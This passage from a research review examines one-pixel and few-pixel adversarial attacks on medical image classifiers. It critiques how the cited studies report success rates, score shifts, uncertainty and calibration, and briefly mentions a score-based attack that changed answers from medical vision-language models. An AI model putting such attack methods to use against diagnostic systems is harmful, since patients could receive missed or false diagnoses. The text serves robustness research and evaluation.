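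In chest X-rays too, normal images were much easier to flip than diseased ones. The attack changed the diagnosis from normal to diseased in 95 of 100 images (95%), and from diseased to normal in 156 of about 400 (39%). The paper concludes the opposite because it compares the number of flips in each direction, not the rates.

### Why the mitosis detector is different

In the tissue experiment by Korpihalkola and colleagues, the normal tiles were probably much further from the decision boundary than the mitosis tiles, even though the score limits for the two classes look symmetrical. The mitosis tiles whose searches continued past the first population had an average score of 0.96, which is 3.2 in log-odds. Randomly chosen normal tiles in the follow-up averaged 0.00048, which is −7.6, so a pixel would have to shift the log-odds more than twice as far to flip a normal tile with that score.

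The size of the visible sign of disease may also matter. A dividing cell takes up a small part of a 64-by-64 tile, so one bright pixel can disrupt it more easily than it can make a cloudy lung look clear. This fits the group's idea that the detector works by finding dark blobs. The group also suggests that mitosis tiles may vary more than normal ones. These explanations have not been tested directly, but an image's distance from the decision boundary could explain both the pneumonia and the mitosis results without a general rule that healthy or diseased images are easier to flip.

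### Which direction matters more to patients?

Tsai and colleagues interviewed a chest doctor who worried only about flips from disease to normal. A patient with a false alarm will probably have further tests or treatment, during which doctors may notice the mistake, but a patient whose disease the classifier misses may get neither. By this standard, a 64% success rate at making a classifier miss mitosis is more serious than the same rate at making it falsely report pneumonia.

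False alarms can still cause harm. For example, labelling a harmless nodule as basal cell carcinoma could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. The most dangerous result on skin images, though, is probably that 15 of 100 attacks on melanoma images produced a benign label. The low success rates for hiding disease apply only to the pixel budgets tested. Wang, Wildgruber and Wang (2024), in *Attacking medical images with minimal noise*, flipped diseased images to normal on a ResNet-50 by changing between 7 and 55 pixels.

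The same doctor thought one X-ray labelled "infiltration" was actually normal. If the label is wrong, an attack that flips such an image to "normal" corrects the diagnosis, but the experiment would count it as a dangerous success. Nobody knows how many of the 54 infiltration images that became normal were mislabelled.

### Do newer models have the same weakness?

Tsai and colleagues repeated the COVID-19 attacks on DenseNet121, another convolutional network. Changing one pixel flipped the diagnosis for 18% of normal images, 4% of pneumonia images and 1% of COVID-19 images, close to the ResNet50 results. Normal images were therefore easiest to flip on both networks, but the networks were trained on the same images and could share the same biases.

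Morshed and colleagues found almost no comparable evidence for vision transformers or for the image encoders in foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for use in many tasks. They warn that this gap does not show that newer models are either safer or more vulnerable. Tsai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defense for Medical Images*, made one-pixel adversarial examples from skin, pathology, OCT and chest images. Their study does not fill the gap because they used the examples to test denoising and measured the quality of the restored images.

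Tests on everyday photographs, at least, show that transformers can be vulnerable to very sparse changes. In *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025), a gradient-based attack on a CIFAR-10 transformer changed, on average, fewer than three of an image's 150,528 colour values. Accuracy fell from about 97% to 92–94%, depending on the size of change allowed. A one-pixel attack can change three values across their full range, but all three must belong to the same pixel, which a black-box attacker would have to find without gradients.

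Success rates are much higher when attacks can change more pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports results for XCiT, a vision transformer, on ImageNet. Changing 50 pixels with a black-box random search left only 40.3% of the test images correctly classified, and a gradient-based attack left 30.5%. *GreedyPixel* (2025), a black-box attack that changes pixels one after another, also had high success rates on a transformer, but it is not limited to a handful of pixels.

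Comparisons of transformers with convolutional networks give conflicting results. In *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021), changing 256 pixels reduced one transformer's accuracy to 5.98%, compared with 13.95% for ResNet-50 and 23.59% for ResNet-101. The paper concludes that transformers are less robust than ResNets, but a Wide ResNet had the lowest accuracy, 1.33%. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), which used a different gradient-based attack on 100 ImageNet photographs, found plain transformers more robust than hybrids that include convolutional layers.

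*Patch-Fool* (2022) suggests that the arrangement of the changed pixels matters. Transformers were more robust than ResNets when the changes were spread thinly over many patches, but less robust when many fell in one patch. A one-pixel attack changes one of the 256 pixels in a typical 16-by-16 patch, so transformers might do relatively well against it. But this extrapolates a long way, because the smallest attacks in those comparisons changed 0.05% of the image, or about 25 pixels at 224 by 224.

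Medical studies of transformers have mostly used attacks that change the whole image slightly, and their results also conflict. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) notes that relatively few studies have attacked medical transformers, and cites two that found them more resilient than convolutional networks. In *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025), by contrast, a transformer was the most accurate model on unaltered skin images, but its accuracy fell to 27.6% under attack, below that of ResNet-50 and VGG16.

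Curl and colleagues also report higher attack success rates on transformers than on convolutional networks across their four medical collections. When the attacker knew the model's weights, average success rates ranged from 79.6% to 99.5% for convolutional networks and were at least 99.5% for transformers. These rates include images the models had already misclassified before the attack, so the gap may partly reflect differences in their original accuracy.

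*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* (2026) describes the medical attack closest to a few-pixel attack in the access it needs. It targets models that answer questions about images and uses only the scores they give to possible next words. It changed more than 40% of initially correct multiple-choice answers on models that included two versions of MedGemma, Google's medical model. The attack favoured smooth changes spread across the image, almost the opposite of altering a single pixel. An attacker who sees only scores can therefore mislead a current medical model, but nobody has shown that changing one pixel would be enough.

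## How many pixels does it take on larger images?

Larger images are usually harder to flip by changing one pixel, but the usual comparison exaggerates the difference. Morshed and colleagues contrast success rates of 68% on CIFAR-10 and 16% on ImageNet, and attribute the drop to larger inputs and richer features. But the 68% is based on the best of nine attacks per image, and the 16% on a single attack. It is fairer to compare the 16% with the 23% to 35% success rates of a single untargeted attack on the original CIFAR-10 images. The photographs, classes and networks also differ between the two datasets, so size may explain only part of the remaining gap.

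### What changes with size

A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, 49 times as many as a 32-by-32 image. If a classifier responded only to average brightness, changing one pixel in the small version of a picture would have the same effect as changing 49 in the large version. Real classifiers respond much more to some pixels than to others, so 49 is only a rough guide.

The search also has more positions to cover. The table assumes 100 candidates and 100 generations, which allow 10,100 queries in total.

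| Image size | Pixels | One pixel's share of the image | Most positions in the first population | Most positions in a full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 1,024 | 0.098% | 10% | all |
| 64 by 64 | 4,096 | 0.024% | 2.4% | all |
| 224 by 224 | 50,176 | 0.002% | 0.2% | 20% |
| 1,024 by 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

A lower success rate on large images could therefore mean either that fewer of their pixels can change the predicted label or that the search missed more of those that can.

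Evolutionary attacks tend to do worse against networks built for high-resolution images. In *PISA*, Wang, Yin and colleagues give one possible reason, the "curse of dimensionality", in which the number of possible solutions grows exponentially with the number of variables. This is a serious problem for attacks that can alter the whole image, because a 224-by-224 colour image contains 150,528 values. A one-pixel attack has only five variables at any image size, and a larger image only widens the range of the two coordinates. The problem grows when an attack is allowed to change more pixels, since 30 colour pixels require 150 variables.

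Resizing can weaken the change before it reaches the classifier. Suppose a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel X-ray is shrunk to 224 by 224 by averaging. Each new pixel then combines about 21 original ones, so turning one original pixel from black to white, a change of 255 levels, shifts the new pixel by only about 12. To control that new pixel fully, an attacker would have to change all of the roughly 21 original pixels. Some other resizing methods use only a few of the original pixels, so a single altered pixel could remain almost unchanged or disappear.

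The medical experiments discussed here count changed pixels at the classifier's input, after any resizing. A successful "one-pixel" attack on a 224 by 224 input may therefore require changing many more pixels in the stored file.

### The same medical images at two sizes

Tsai and Lin (2024), in *Medical images under tampering*, made a more direct comparison by attacking small and large versions of the same two medical collections, one of 100,000 tiles of stained colon tissue and the other of 10,015 skin photographs. The small versions came from MedMNIST, which contains medical images shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, and they enlarged these to 32 by 32. The large versions were the source images at 224 by 224.

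Tsai and Lin trained a ResNet50 for each collection at each size and ran 100 untargeted one-pixel attacks per class, using only images that the network had classified correctly. On colon tissue, the success rate fell sharply at the larger size. So few large tiles changed label that the researchers did not analyse the new labels. The successful attacks still included serious errors, such as a colorectal cancer tile that the classifier relabelled as normal colon lining. Tiles showing only background never changed label.

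On skin photographs, image size had no consistent effect. The attack changed the predicted class of dermatofibromas more often at the larger size, mostly to basal cell carcinoma. Tsai and Lin suggest that the two classes look similar to the network, and conclude that larger images are not always harder to attack.

The dermatofibroma result is weak evidence about image size, because the collection contains so few of these images that Tsai and Lin probably attacked the same ones repeatedly. The networks for large and small images were also trained separately, so they may have learned different boundaries between the two classes. To isolate the effect of size, one could enlarge the small images to 224 by 224 without adding detail, train a third network on them, and compare all three.

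Most of the large colon tiles survived the one-pixel attack, although the paper's abstract says that medical images struggle to survive one. Morshed and colleagues chart the study's success rate at around 90%, which also doesn't reflect the result for these tiles.

### Starting with noise and removing pixels

Researchers testing few-pixel attacks usually fix the number of altered pixels and count how many images the classifier then labels differently. In *Attacking medical images with minimal noise*, Wang and colleagues instead looked for the smallest number of altered pixels that would change each image's label. They expected a one-pixel change to be impractical on 224 by 224 images, so they started by altering the whole image.

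Their method, decrease group differential evolution (DGDE), first adds random noise to the image, retrying if necessary, until the classifier gives the wrong label. It then keeps a random subset of the altered pixels and restores the rest to their original values. If the label is still wrong, the subset becomes the new starting point, and the process repeats with fewer pixels.

Write x for the original image, c for its correct label (1 for diseased, 0 for normal), f for the classifier's label, and e_g for the set of changes after g rounds. Each new set must satisfy

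f(x + e_(g+1)) = 1 − c, with e_(g+1) ⊂ e_g.

The first condition keeps the label wrong, and the second allows only pixels from the previous set. Most of the reduction happened within the first 400 rounds. The classifier's score for disease stayed below 0.5 throughout but tended to rise as the method removed pixels, so the final images were only just misclassified.

Wang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with three kinds of diseased images, trying to make each one look normal:

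| Images | Tested with noise | Flipped by noise | Average pixels left | Range | Average share of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays with emphysema | 374 | 100% | 30 | 11–55 | 0.060% |
| Malignant skin lesions | 103 | 64% | 18 | 7–35 | 0.036% |
| Retinas with diabetic damage | 1,156 | 100% | 11 | 7–21 | 0.022% |

Each share is the number of changed pixels divided by the total number of pixels, so 30/50,176 is about 0.06%. These attacks change many more pixels than a one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10, but all three averages are smaller shares of the image than one CIFAR-10 pixel, which is 0.098%.

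### How much of this is differential evolution?

Random removal explains why the pixel count falls, but it is hard to tell what differential evolution contributes. The paper gives the standard formulas for mutation, crossover and selection. Ordinary mutation creates new positions and colours by adding differences between candidates, whereas DGDE is supposed to keep only pixels from the previous set. The paper does not explain how these two rules work together.

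The "group" that decreases may be the set of altered pixels. The paper's notation uses five numbers for each pixel's position and colour, and the full set of changes contains many of these five-number entries. In standard differential evolution, each candidate describes a complete altered image, and the population usually stays the same size.

Wang and colleagues say that DGDE alters fewer pixels than traditional differential evolution, but they report no test of the two methods on the same images. They also did not test random removal alone. If random removal gave similar pixel counts, the evolutionary steps would be unnecessary.

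### Is the final count really the minimum?

DGDE finds a number of pixels that is enough to flip an image, but fewer might also work. Suppose pixel A could flip the image alone, and B and C could flip it together. If the search discards A and keeps B and C, it will finish with two pixels, because A cannot return. A rule that only allows removal makes such dead ends likely, although Wang and colleagues argue that random search avoids them.

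The starting noise also limits the method. A pixel might flip the classification if it were bright yellow, but the noise may have made it dark grey. If the method only removes pixels, it will never try the better colour. Running it several times with different noise would give more chances of finding a smaller set. Restoring each remaining pixel in turn would show whether any single pixel was unnecessary. For a set of 30, this would take 30 queries.

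The average also leaves out images that never flipped. Suppose four images need 1, 4, 9 and 30 pixels, and a fifth never flips. The average for the four successes is 11 pixels. The success rate across all five images is 20% with a budget of one pixel, 60% with ten and 80% with 30. Reporting the success rate at each budget would count the images that never flipped and make the results easier to compare with other attacks.

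The average pixel counts include only images that random noise flipped, which matters most for the skin images. Noise flipped about 66 of the 103, so DGDE had no successful attack to reduce for the other 37. If those 37 are assumed to need more pixels than any of the successes, the median for all 103 images is the 52nd-lowest count among the 66, well above the middle of the successful group. The lower average for skin (18) than for chest X-rays (30) therefore does not show that skin images were easier to flip. Nor do the 37 failures prove that those images resist attack, because a few carefully chosen pixels might work where random noise did not.

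The averages may also come from far fewer images than the noise tests. Wang and colleagues do not say how many images they used. The standard deviations are 13.9 pixels for chest X-rays, 11.2 for skin images and 4.8 for retinal images, and the highest and lowest counts are only 2.5 to 3.2 standard deviations apart. If the counts followed a bell curve, that range would be typical of about 6 to 11 images, while the range for hundreds of images would usually exceed five standard deviations. The counts may not follow a bell curve, so this is only an inference, but the paper's progress graphs do use just 15 randomly chosen images.

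Changes to only a few pixels can still be easy to see, so the method in *Black Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi Objective Optimisation* (2023) tries to reduce both the number of pixels changed and the size of the changes. Thirty faint pixels might be harder to see than one bright yellow pixel.

### Why did one pixel work on other images of the same size?

In 2023, Tsai and colleagues changed the classifier's output on many 224-by-224 images by altering a single pixel, while the lowest count Wang and colleagues reported for DGDE was seven pixels. Much of this apparent conflict comes from the direction of the attack. On grey images with a single label, altering one pixel often made the classifier label a normal image as diseased, but rarely made it label a diseased image as normal. Wang and colleagues reported pixel counts only for attacks that hide disease.

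The direction of the attack does not fully explain the difference, because one pixel also hid disease in 15% of attacks on skin photographs and 39% of those on X-rays with several possible labels. The classifiers differed too, and DGDE may have missed smaller sets of pixels, including single pixels that would have worked with a different colour. No one has run both methods on the same images and classifier, which would show how much each difference matters.

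Wang and colleagues found that noise was much less effective at flipping normal images, but they give no figures. This may be because their classifiers tended to label noisy images as normal. If so, starting with noise would favour attacks that hide disease, and the 100% success rates for chest and retinal images would partly reflect that tendency. Running the classifiers on pure noise would be an easy way to check.

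### Faster searches for high-resolution images

*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) shows how much the search method can affect one-pixel results on ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels. It attacked 1,000 photographs on each network, with up to 10,000 queries per image for the two networks below.

| Search method | Success on Inception v3 | Success on VGG-16 | Average queries per success |
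|---|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution | 7.1% | 11.1% | 1,367 and 1,555 |
| Consensus-based optimisation | 7.5% | 11.0% | 1,131 and 1,257 |
| Natural evolution strategies | 2.5% | 3.1% | 1,543 and 1,462 |
| One candidate with random jumps | 4.3% | 4.8% | 32 and 30 |

Consensus-based optimisation moves its candidates towards a weighted average that favours the best ones, while adding random variation. It did about as well as differential evolution. Natural evolution strategies sample changes around a point to estimate which direction improves the result. They did much worse, perhaps because testing neighbouring positions gives so little information about where the best pixel lies.

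The random-jump method keeps one candidate and moves only when a jump improves the result. It needed only about 30 queries per success, but it flipped fewer than half as many images as differential evolution on VGG-16. Its query count is low partly because it succeeded only on easier images, so a faster attack isn't necessarily better unless its success rate is similar.

The same caution applies to OPA4HR, a one-pixel attack for high-resolution images published in March 2026. Morshed and colleagues report that it reduced queries by about 50.3% in tests on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16. They describe it as a momentum finite-difference method. A finite difference estimates a slope by making a small change and measuring how much the score moves:

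slope ≈ (score after the change − score before) / size of the change.

Momentum combines the latest slope measurement with earlier ones, so one misleading measurement has less influence on the next step. This can help a search adjust a pixel's colour when it has no access to the network's gradients. Choosing a position is harder because a pixel must move by at least one row or column, and changing the neighbouring pixel may have a very different effect.

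Morshed and colleagues report a 50.3% reduction in queries without giving a success rate or naming the attack they compare against. If that attack needed 40,000 queries, theirs would still need about 20,000. That reduction would be useful, but a 224-by-224 image has 49 times as many possible pixel positions as a 32-by-32 one.

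## How is the shift in a prediction measured?

The prediction shift is the change in a class's score between the original and the altered image. It distinguishes an attack that lowers the true class's score to 0.49 from one that lowers it to 0.01, even when a success rate counts both as successes. It also measures the effect of attacks that almost worked, which a success rate counts as failures. Researchers report the shift in several ways, and the choice can change which of two attacks looks stronger.

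### Four measures of one attack

In the earlier skin lesion example, changing one pixel moved the three scores from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.41, 0.49 and 0.10.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in the true class's score | 0.67 − 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Rise in the wrong class's score | 0.49 − 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Change in the true class's log-odds | ln(0.41/0.59) − ln(0.67/0.33) | −1.1 |
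| Average score among successful attacks | 0.49 ÷ 1 | 0.49 |

The drop and the rise differ slightly because the third class gained the remaining 0.01. They are always equal when there are only two classes, but they can be unrelated when one X-ray has several disease labels.

The last measure is the average winning wrong-class score across successful attacks. Su and colleagues call it "confidence", and Tsai and colleagues call it the average confidence level. If a second image flips with a winning score of 0.90 and a third image doesn't flip, the average is (0.49 + 0.90)/2, or about 0.70, with the third image left out. This average doesn't measure a shift, because it ignores where the scores started: a winning score of 0.90 could have risen from 0.02 or from 0.45.

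### Large changes near zero

The attacks on the mitosis detector show how much the scale matters. These are the median scores that Korpihalkola and colleagues report for searches that continued past their first population, with the changes calculated from them:

| | Mitosis tiles | Normal tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Median score, before and after | 0.96 → 0.14 | 0.048 → 0.31 |
| Change in score | −0.82 | +0.26 |
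| Relative change | −85% | +546% |
| Log-odds, before and after | 3.2 → −1.8 | −3.0 → −0.8 |
| Change in log-odds | −5.0 | +2.2 |

The attack on normal tiles looks more than six times as strong when measured by relative change, but it had less than half the effect when measured in log-odds. A score can't fall by more than 100%, but a score of 0.048 could rise by almost 2,000%, so relative change can make rises from low scores look larger than falls. Log-odds treat rises and falls equally. The median normal tile would keep its label, since its score of 0.31 is still below the threshold of 0.5.

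A large change in log-odds can also have no clinical effect. If the score rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, it increases a hundredfold and the log-odds shift by 4.6, but the detector still classifies the tile as normal. A rise from 0.45 to 0.55 shifts the log-odds by only 0.4 but changes the label. The first change would matter only if a hospital used the score itself, for example to decide which images a doctor reads first.

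Log-odds are also sensitive to rounding near 0 and 1. Tsai and colleagues print "~100%" for any score above 99.94%. That could mean log-odds of 7.4 or 15, so readers cannot calculate the shift from the printed score.

The medians in the table leave out the searches that stopped early and barely moved the score. With those searches included, the average shift is about 0.55 across all mitosis tiles and about 0.002 across all normal tiles. Leaving them out makes the average shift for normal tiles look more than a hundred times larger.

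### How the stopping rule changes the result

A search that stops at the first flip usually reports a smaller shift than one that continues until it converges. In one search by Korpihalkola and colleagues, the first population nearly flipped a mitosis tile, with a score of almost 0.5. The score fell below 0.1 within a few generations and reached its minimum of about 0.03 after 40. In log-odds, the fall from 0.5 to 0.03 is about 3.5, slightly more than the fall from 0.96 to 0.5. With the same pixel budget and detector, a search that stopped as soon as the score fell below 0.5 could have missed about half of the shift in log-odds.

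Tsai and colleagues stopped their searches at the first flips, so their scores should not be compared directly with those from the mitosis detector. Su and colleagues found that the true class's score sometimes dropped abruptly from one generation to the next, so even a search that stops early can end well past the boundary. This may be why the winning score averaged 0.835 when normal X-rays in the COVID-19 collection flipped to a disease.

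The stopping threshold can be unclear even within one study. In one version of Su and colleagues' paper, a search on the Kaggle images ended when the target-class score reached 50%, but in another version the threshold is 90%. Their average winning score of 79% on the first network would mean either that many searches overshot a 50% threshold or that many flipped the label without reaching a 90% threshold.

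The fitness function also matters. Su and colleagues attribute the low winning scores on ImageNet to a search that only lowered the true class's score, and they expect other fitness functions to give different results. To compare attacks fairly, researchers could record each image's scores at the first flip, if there is one, and again after a fixed number of queries, whether or not the image flipped.

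### When a stronger attack has a lower average

Tsai and colleagues expected the average winning score to rise as they changed more pixels. When they tried to make COVID-19 X-rays look normal, it fell instead:

| Pixels changed | Flips out of 200 | Average winning score | Sum of winning scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 0.718 | 2.154 |
| Two | 4 | 0.720 | 2.880 |
| Three | 5 | 0.653 | 3.265 |

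Suppose the four images that flipped with two pixels also flipped with three and kept the same scores. The fifth image's winning score would then be 3.265 − 2.880, or about 0.385, which is enough to win in a three-class task if the other scores are, say, 0.31 and 0.305. One barely successful attack on a new image could therefore explain the whole fall, even if no attack became weaker.

Tsai and colleagues similarly suggest that the newly flipped images were harder to attack and so had lower scores. They did not publish the individual scores, so different images may instead have flipped each time, or the scores of all the successful attacks may have fallen slightly. The results from their second network, DenseNet121, also fit the first explanation. Its average score fell from 0.711 to 0.671 to 0.603 as the number of flips rose from two to three to four. If the earlier successes kept their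 scores, the new images scored about 0.59 and 0.40.

The average can also rise when an attack succeeds on fewer images. For X-rays of other kinds of pneumonia, changing two pixels made the first network classify five images as normal, and changing three pixels did so for only four, but the average winning score rose from 0.857 to 0.915. Dropping one image with a score of about 0.625 from the average would be enough to cause this rise.

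Multiplying the average winning score by the success rate removes some of the problem, because it counts each failure as zero. For the COVID-19 X-rays, the result rises from 0.011 to 0.014 to 0.016. The measure is still crude because it treats an attack that raised the "normal" score to 0.48 the same as one that had no effect.

The same selection effect may appear when researchers compare search methods. On one of Su and colleagues' networks, random search flipped 49.7% of the images with an average winning score of 87.7%, while differential evolution flipped 68.7% with an average of 79.4%. Differential evolution's average may be lower because it also flipped harder images. If the easier images scored the same under both methods, the extra images that differential evolution flipped would have averaged about 58%. But random search also kept the best of its tries, while differential evolution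 could stop early, which would also make differential evolution's average lower than random search's. On VGG16, differential evolution had the higher average score, at 65.3% compared with 59.9% for random search, so selection doesn't explain every difference.

### Measuring uncertainty on breast ultrasound

*One Pixel Can Change the Diagnosis* (Huang, Sahel and colleagues, 2025) measured a classifier's uncertainty as well as its scores before and after one pixel changed. The study used a ResNet-50 and BUSI, a public collection of breast ultrasound images. A one-pixel attack fooled the classifier on 17 test images it had originally got right. Setting a single pixel to black, to imitate a fault in the device, fooled it on 29.

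The simpler change fooled more images, which is odd because a one-pixel attack can normally choose black. If both tests used the same images and classifier, the attack failed to find a pixel that would have worked on at least 12 of the images. The figure of 29 is also weak evidence of how often a real fault would change a diagnosis. If the group tried many positions and counted an image when any of them worked, a fault in one random place would change the prediction for far fewer images.

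The group measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on afterwards and runs the same image through the network many times, so that the scores vary from run to run. Four measures summarise the results:

- Maximum class probability is the highest class score, usually after averaging the runs. A low value means high uncertainty.
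- Predictive variance is how much the scores vary between runs.
- Expected Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average distance between sets of scores, usually taken by comparing the runs in pairs. It is zero when all the runs agree.
- Mutual information is the entropy of the average scores minus the average entropy of the individual runs. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, is highest when all classes have equal scores.

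A made-up example with two classes and only two runs shows how they differ. The scores are for "malignant".

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Maximum class probability | Variance | Divergence between runs | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scan B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1.76 | 0.37 |
| Scan C | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For scan A, neither run clearly favors one class. For scan B, each run gives one class a fairly high probability, but the two runs favor different classes. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, call the uncertainty in scan A aleatoric, meaning that it comes from the data and would remain however much training data the network had. The uncertainty in scan B is epistemic, meaning that the network has learned too little about images like that one.

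Huang and colleagues use maximum class probability to measure aleatoric uncertainty and the other three measures for epistemic uncertainty. The first choice is imperfect, since scans A and B have the same maximum probability. The other three overlap so heavily that a rise in all of them is closer to one finding than to three. Smith and Gal show that variance approximates mutual information. The expected divergence becomes exactly the mutual information if each run is compared with the average instead of with the other runs.

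Average uncertainty rose on all four measures after the pixel changed, both for images that fooled the classifier and for those that did not. The classifier was already more uncertain about the images that later fooled it, so part of the difference between the two groups after the attack was there before it. This fits the idea that changing one pixel mostly flips predictions for images that are already near the decision boundary.

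*Image Noise Reveals Weaknesses in Breast Ultrasound AI*, a 2026 report on a different robustness study, says that BUSI contains 780 scans from 600 patients, so the test set was probably small. Musah, Kalaiwo and colleagues found duplicate images in BUSI (*Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound*, 2025). If copies of one scan are in both the training and test sets, a classifier can appear more confident than it would be on a new patient's scan.

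### Flips that lower uncertainty

Although the averages don't show it, Huang and colleagues found small regions of some images where blacking out one pixel both flipped the prediction and reduced the classifier's uncertainty. A hospital that sent only uncertain cases to a doctor could miss these errors.

Smith and Gal explain why attacks can have this effect. An attack that raises a wrong class's score towards 1 also lowers the entropy, and mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the average scores. With two classes and an average score of 0.99 for the wrong one, the mutual information is at most 0.056, far below scan B's 0.37. They also found "holes" in Monte Carlo dropout, where a network trained on handwritten digits was confident about images that were essentially nonsense.

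In a test on photographs of cats and dogs, a repeated gradient attack changed the whole image slightly. A randomly chosen adversarial image had higher entropy than a randomly chosen ordinary or noisy one only about 7% of the time, but higher mutual information 73% of the time. As a warning sign, high entropy was therefore worse than chance, while high mutual information helped somewhat.

The average rise in uncertainty on ultrasound images seems to conflict with the low entropy on cats and dogs, but the stopping rule could explain some of the difference. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary leaves two classes with nearly equal probabilities, so uncertainty is high. Continuing the search can raise the wrong class's probability and reduce that uncertainty. Testing this would require measuring uncertainty at several points during the same search.

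An attack can also target a model's uncertainty directly. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that make a model's correct answers look doubtful, or its wrong answers look certain, without changing any predicted label. These attacks would all count as failures under a success rate based on label changes.

### Why scores need calibration

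A fall in the detector's score from 0.96 to 0.14 means it went from 96% sure to 14% sure only if its scores are calibrated. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes a calibrated classifier as one that, when its confidence is p, is correct a fraction p of the time. The usual test, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. If a bin holds 100 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95 and 80 are correct, its gap is 0.15.

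Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides the raw values by a single number, T, before turning them into scores. *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026) needed a T of about 2.5 for its skin classifier. If the mitosis detector needed the same correction, the log-odds shift would shrink from 5.0 to 2.0, and the score would fall from 0.78 to 0.33 instead of from 0.96 to 0.14. The label would still flip, because dividing by T does not change which class scores highest, so the success rate would stay the same.

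A correction fitted to one hospital's images may not work on another's. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models* (2026) fitted temperature scaling on one chest X-ray collection and tested it on a second. Confidence in wrong answers rose in all four settings because the fitted temperature was below 1, which pushed the scores towards the extremes.

If a classifier is well calibrated, its score before an attack can be read as a probability, but the score afterward measures only how the classifier responded to a pixel chosen to change that score. Every tile in the mitosis-to-normal attack was labeled "mitosis", so a score of 0.14 after the attack could not mean that 14% of such tiles contained dividing cells. *CalCErt* (2026) calculates a limit on how much an attack could worsen a medical classifier's calibration. Its guarantees cover changes only up to a certain overall size, measured as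 the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values, and turning one pixel from black to white may exceed that size.

Rescaling cannot repair the confidence values of some newer models. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) asked MedGemma to state its confidence in its labels for patches of bowel tissue. On about 8,000 patches used for calibration, the model never stated a confidence below 0.90, even when it was wrong. The fitted T was 200, which the paper attributes partly to the range of values it searched. Rescaling with this T squeezes every stated confidence into a range from about 0.50 to 0.52, so an attack could change the model's answer with almost no shift in confidence.

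## Does a failed search show that a classifier is robust?

A failed search usually doesn't show that a classifier is robust. It could mean that no permitted change fools the classifier on that image, or that the search missed one that does. Differential evolution (DE) tries at most a few tens of thousands of changes out of millions or billions, so it can easily miss one that works. A successful search is more conclusive because it proves that at least one such change exists.

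A measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of images that are vulnerable. If an attack changes the predicted class of 18 of 100 images, at least 18 are vulnerable, and the real number could be anything up to 100. Accuracy under attack is likewise an upper bound, and a better attack can lower it without any change to the network. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* gives an example from a public challenge to attack a handwritten-digit classifier. The winning black-box attack of 2017 reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%, and a later random search, which adds squares to the image, reduced it to 88.25%. These attacks could change the whole image slightly, but the same reasoning applies to one-pixel attacks.

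### More pixels should never mean fewer flips

One simple check can reveal that a search is missing flips. An attacker who may change three pixels can always change one and leave the other two as they were, so any image that one pixel can flip is also vulnerable to a three-pixel attack. If Vₖ is the set of images that some change to at most k pixels can flip, then

V₁ ⊆ V₂ ⊆ V₃.

The true success rate can stay level or rise as the pixel budget grows, but it cannot fall. Tsai and colleagues report 12 series of rates for one, two and three pixels on greyscale images with a single label. Three of the series, all from the COVID-19 collection, break this rule:

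| Network and direction | One pixel | Two pixels | Three pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, normal to disease | 18% | 17% | 16% |
| ResNet50, normal to disease | 21% | 23% | 22% |
| ResNet50, pneumonia to normal | 4% | 5% | 4% |

The three DenseNet121 rates probably come from the same images, because the collection has only 100 normal test images. In that case, at least two images that flipped with one pixel did not flip with three, so the three-pixel search must have missed successful attacks on them. If each rate came from a different set of 100 images, sampling error could explain the fall from 18% to 16%, since the standard error of the difference would be about five percentage points.

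The reason is less clear. One possible explanation is chance, since DE starts from random candidates and a second one-pixel search might have flipped 16 images or 20. The other is that the search stayed the same size while the number of variables tripled. Without crossover, each mutation also usually moves all three pixels at once, so the search cannot keep one good pixel while adjusting the other two.

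On the other hand, each three-pixel candidate tests three positions per query, which should help. Success did rise with the pixel budget for normal images in the pneumonia and OCT collections. A difference of two images is too small to show whether bad luck or an undersized search caused it, but either way the true three-pixel rate for DenseNet121 is at least 18%, not 16%.

In *Art-Attack* (2022), the success rate of targeted attacks rose with each increase from one to three to five pixels on all three classifiers tested. On one of them, DE succeeded in 4.1% of attacks with one pixel, 10.7% with three and 13.3% with five. The gain from three to five pixels was less than three percentage points on every classifier. Perhaps few more images become vulnerable with five pixels, or the search becomes less effective as the number of variables grows.

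Su and colleagues' results also seem to break the rule, with untargeted success rates of 86.53% for three pixels and 86.34% for five. They write that both tests used the All Convolutional Network, but a table caption lists Network in Network for the five-pixel test. If the caption is right, the results don't break the rule, because it applies only to attacks on the same network.

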